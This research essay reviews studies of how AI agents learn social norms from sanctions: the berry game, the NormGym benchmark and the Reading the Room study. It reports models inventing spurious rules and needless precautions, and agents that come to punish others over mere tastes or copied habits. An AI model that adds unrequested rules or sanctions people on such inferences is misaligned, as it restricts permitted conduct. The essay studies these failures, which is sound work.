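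Suppose members would play music on 10% of occasions without a rule against it and on 0.5% with one. Twenty quiet occasions in a row are then about 7 times as probable with the rule (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90) as without it (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12), so the learner can gain evidence for the rule without hearing a reprimand. But this comparison assumes that members have no other reason to be quiet. If they disliked music, they might also play it on only 0.5% of occasions without a rule, and the silence would then favour neither explanation.

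### A classifier trained on public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that learn what their group punishes and then help punish it. The agents learn by reinforcement: they try actions and come to prefer those that earn more reward. In one of the two games, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of a given colour grow faster when that colour makes up more of the field, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them prefer eating to planting.

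Agents can also zap one another. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards costs it 10 points and removes it from the game for a while. Every agent receives a record of all the occasions on which one agent could have zapped another. It uses the record to train a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and estimates how likely the group is to punish the agent in it. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

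loss = −(1/M) × Σ [z × log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) × log(1 − Ψ(c))]

Here M is the number of opportunities, c is the scene, z is 1 if a zap followed and 0 otherwise, and Ψ(c) is the classifier's estimate. The loss is smallest when the estimate equals the actual rate of zapping in such scenes. An agent then gets a bonus for zapping when Ψ(c) is at least 0.5 and a penalty for zapping when it is lower.

Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour and earned more in total, although they zapped about as often as groups without it. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early chance patterns of planting and punishing had reinforced themselves.

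The classifier cannot distinguish motives because its training data label every zap as disapproval, even though agents in these games also zap one another to get at food. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifier may at first have learned a rule as simple as zapping an agent that might compete for a visible berry. Once every agent earns a bonus for zapping in such situations, a tactic for competing over food becomes the group's standard.

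Something similar could happen in the workshop. If the classifier were trained on the reprimands of people who just hate noise, it would give about 73% for music and 5% for anything else, the same as if those people were enforcing a norm. An agent that followed the classifier would start to reprimand people for playing music. If such agents gradually replaced all the people who hate noise, the reprimands would continue, whereas they would have stopped if they had depended only on a shared taste. The agents would have been wrong to infer a convention from the original reprimands, but they would have created one by acting on that inference.

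A classifier that keeps training may also forget a successful norm, because new examples stop arriving once agents stop doing what the group punishes. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stop the training after a fixed time. In the second game, where agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, groups whose classifiers kept training earned high rewards early and much lower ones later, though the researchers could not establish why. The drawback of stopping is that the classifier can't adjust when the group changes what it disapproves of, so the agent may go on enforcing a rule that the others have dropped.

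### Learning an arbitrary rule in NormGym

A language model that behaves well in a familiar setting may be recalling a rule it has read about. Li and colleagues therefore built NormGym around 50 arbitrary rules. A newcomer enters a simulated café with a few other agents, where one hidden rule applies to everyone. For example, the rule may be that everyone must leave by the left door, that nobody may move on three turns in a row, that the queue must zigzag, or that agents in orange shirts must sit in a particular corner. Whenever an agent breaks the rule, a red X marks that agent for one step.

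The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the rule is. It then starts new episodes in which it can consult its last answer but not revise it. It has to reach two goals, such as a seat and then an exit, and the shortest route always breaks the rule. Success means reaching both goals without a single violation:

| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in unfamiliar rooms | Goals reached in the café, with or without violations |
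|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

The last row suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty is finding the rule, since it can usually follow a rule it knows. Human participants reached 88% on 25 of the rules, but that figure counts only the best performance among the roughly four people who tried each rule. It shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how well they usually do.

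The models' statements of the rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both watching others and breaking the rule themselves.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move close to members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves, none of which drew a red X, but it changed its conclusion only when it received a red X itself. Every breach in NormGym draws a red X, so the first of those moves should have been enough to refute the conclusion. A single unsanctioned act is weak evidence in the workshop, where members fail to sanction music 27% of the time even if there is a rule against it.

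The models also added rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the separate rules in each model's final answers. It classed 43% of those from Claude Opus 5 as spurious and another 29% as repeating the instructions. For example, Opus 5 correctly described one bent queue but added rules about an exit route and several areas to avoid. Such needless precautions may go unnoticed in practice, because an agent is not sanctioned for staying out of a harmless area.

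Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Its success rate rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

### Copying habits along with the rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can separate an enforced rule from the personal habits of those who follow it. A newcomer discusses exam questions with two established agents. They share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message obeyed a hidden rule, and otherwise reply "No response." The rule might be to include a lightning-bolt emoji, or to write the invented word "plok" instead of "therefore". At first the newcomer only watches the other two, and over 50 questions it takes part increasingly often.

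Newcomers that had only a memory of recent discussions rarely followed the rule. They did better when a second model edited their messages to fit what the group seemed to want, though performance varied widely between rules and models. Some versions of the second model imitated the other agents' messages, while others first wrote down a rule and then applied it. One version compared messages that met with refusal to messages that did not.

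The researchers then gave the established agents individual habits that nobody enforced, such as putting a star in messages or using the word "velmish". Agents that followed the true rule more often also copied more of these habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. In one case the rule required only a lightning bolt, but the agent concluded that every message also needed a star and the words "side" and "velmish". Versions that paid attention to refusals still copied the habits, though somewhat less.

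An agent that copies everything may never discover its mistake, because the others answer as long as its messages include the lightning bolt, and it doesn't find out what would have happened without the star. Wynn and colleagues propose that agents should ask whether a response would have met with a sanction if one feature had been missing. An agent could find out by leaving the star out once. It might not even need to, since the agent that uses "velmish" can take part without one.

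Wynn and colleagues report that newcomers kept copying established agents even when copying put them at a disadvantage. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions under such conditions. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps. Newcomers then gave fewer correct answers and followed the rule less often, and both measures fell by more than half with the best editing model. The researchers infer that copying continued mainly because of these declines, which were steepest for the agents that had copied most before. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because long sonnets could also have made the real rule harder to spot.

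A similar test in NormGym had a different result. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. According to the main analysis, it never mistook the habit for the rule. But in one of the two failures, it included the habit in its answer, interpreting the pauses as a system of queueing and giving way, and missed the ban on using the bottom door.

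The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues tested a strong model on rules it had already mastered, while the newcomer in *Reading the Room* was a small model that had help from others. The measures also differ. NormGym measures whether an agent breaks the rule, so an agent could copy the pauses and still be scored as successful, whereas the messages in *Reading the Room* show the copying directly.

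### What both tests take for granted

In both studies, nobody enforces the irrelevant habits. A workshop member who always wears a red cap has such a habit. If he also shouted at everyone without a red cap, the newcomer would face a different problem, because his taste would now appear in the record of sanctions. Neither study has an agent who sanctions others over a personal preference.

In NormGym, no agent even decides to impose the sanction. The program works it out as

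ω = 1 − w

where w is 1 if the true norm permits a move and 0 if it does not, and ω is 1 when the red X appears. The X therefore marks every breach and nothing else. It has no author who could be acting from dislike or revenge. In *Reading the Room* the established agents do refuse to answer, but only when a message breaks the rule, and both refuse together.

Both tests also reveal to the models that there is a norm to find. NormGym prompts them for one throughout, and in *Reading the Room* the editing models that write down a rule are told that the other agents follow a hidden criterion and reply unhelpfully to anyone who does not. An agent could therefore do perfectly on both tests by treating every sanction as proof of a norm, but it would be wrong about a workshop where people sanctioned noise only because each of them hated it.

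This is a sensible simplification for what the researchers wanted to measure, because a model that cannot find a rule when every sanction points to it is unlikely to find it when some sanctions are misleading. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be noisy and that real groups may have several norms, or norms that change. But sanctions from taste or retaliation differ from simple noise because they can be as regular as sanctions from a norm. Seeing more of them would only make a mistaken agent more confident.

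The berry game is more like the workshop because its agents have different tastes and sometimes zap each other out of competition. But Vinitsky and colleagues studied whether groups would cooperate, and did not test whether an agent could tell one kind of zap from another.

### An experiment with other motives

Researchers could test this in NormGym's café by changing who imposes the red X. Suppose the regulars sometimes give a red X to an agent that leaves by the left door. In some cafés, they do so to enforce a norm against using that door, but only while they believe that the others avoid it and think everyone should. In other cafés, they personally dislike seeing anyone use it. In the rest, each regular marks only agents that block its own way. If the regulars follow the workshop formula, they can mark left-door exits 73% of the time and any other act 5% of the time in every café.

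In the first phase, everyone who uses the left door blocks the regular who could object. The newcomer knows that 50% of cafés have the norm, 30% the shared dislike and 20% the retaliation, and it has to judge how likely it is to be in each kind. However many marks it sees, the correct probabilities are still 50%, 30% and 20%. A simple score adds up the squared differences between the newcomer's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right explanation and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Over many cafés, a newcomer that is always certain of a norm would average 1.00, and one that keeps to the known odds would average 0.62. A model therefore scores better if it recognises that it has learned nothing about motives.

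The second phase uses the two tests from the workshop. In the first, agents use the left door without getting in the onlooker's way. In the second, a message convinces the regulars that the others no longer expect anyone to avoid that door. A model that can reason about motives should change its answers at these points and not before.

Artificial regulars would also allow a test that is hardly possible with people. If the regulars are language models with written memories, researchers can replace the memories of marks for using the left door with memories of others ignoring it, then rerun the same afternoon. Leibo and colleagues' definition of a convention uses almost exactly this operation. If the marks continue, they don't depend on precedents in memory, though they might still depend on a habit that training built into the model.

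The newcomer's success at avoiding sanctions would be a poor measure of how well it understands the regulars' motives. NormGym deducts 0.1 points for each step and 20 for a violation. Suppose the left door saves 20 steps and nobody is in the way. If the regulars only retaliate, avoiding the door loses 2 points. If they have the norm or the dislike, using the door saves 2 points but raises the chance of a mark from 5% to 73%, which loses 13.6 points on average. The newcomer should therefore avoid the door unless it is at least 85% sure that the regulars only retaliate. A model that treated every mark as evidence of a norm would usually make the right choice here without understanding motives.

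That caution becomes harmful when the newcomer can mark others, as the agents in the berry game could. If the regulars merely dislike the left door, a newcomer that mistakes their dislike for a norm will start punishing people on the group's behalf. So the experiment would have to record whom the newcomer marks and what it tells the next newcomer about the door.
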